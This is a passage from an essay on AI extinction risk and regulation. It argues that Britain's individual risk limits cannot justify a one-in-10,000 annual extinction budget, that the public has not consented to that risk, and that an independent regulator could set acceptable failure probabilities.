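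The size of an irrecoverable loss also makes ordinary risk limits unsuitable. A one-in-10,000 chance per year that AI kills everyone would put each person's risk exactly at Britain's limit for members of the public, but it would mean 800,000 deaths a year on average and a 1% chance of extinction within a century. If the British limit for accidents that kill 50 people were tightened in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for eight billion deaths would be about one in 800 billion per year. The British regulator never meant its limits for such a case, but the calculation shows that they do little to justify a risk budget of one in 10,000 for extinction.

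Many of the people exposed to these risks have also never agreed to them. The British limit is ten times stricter for the public than for workers, partly because others impose the risk on the public. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can give informed consent to advanced AI, because nobody can explain or predict what it will do.

Requiring individual consent for every technology would be unreasonable. People who live under a flight path never agreed to the risk of a crash, and one person's objection can't ground every aircraft. But a regulator that doesn't profit from aircraft sales sets a public limit on that risk and can refuse to certify an aircraft. Governments could protect people from AI in a similar way by setting the acceptable probability of failure themselves, or by giving that decision to a body independent of the developers.
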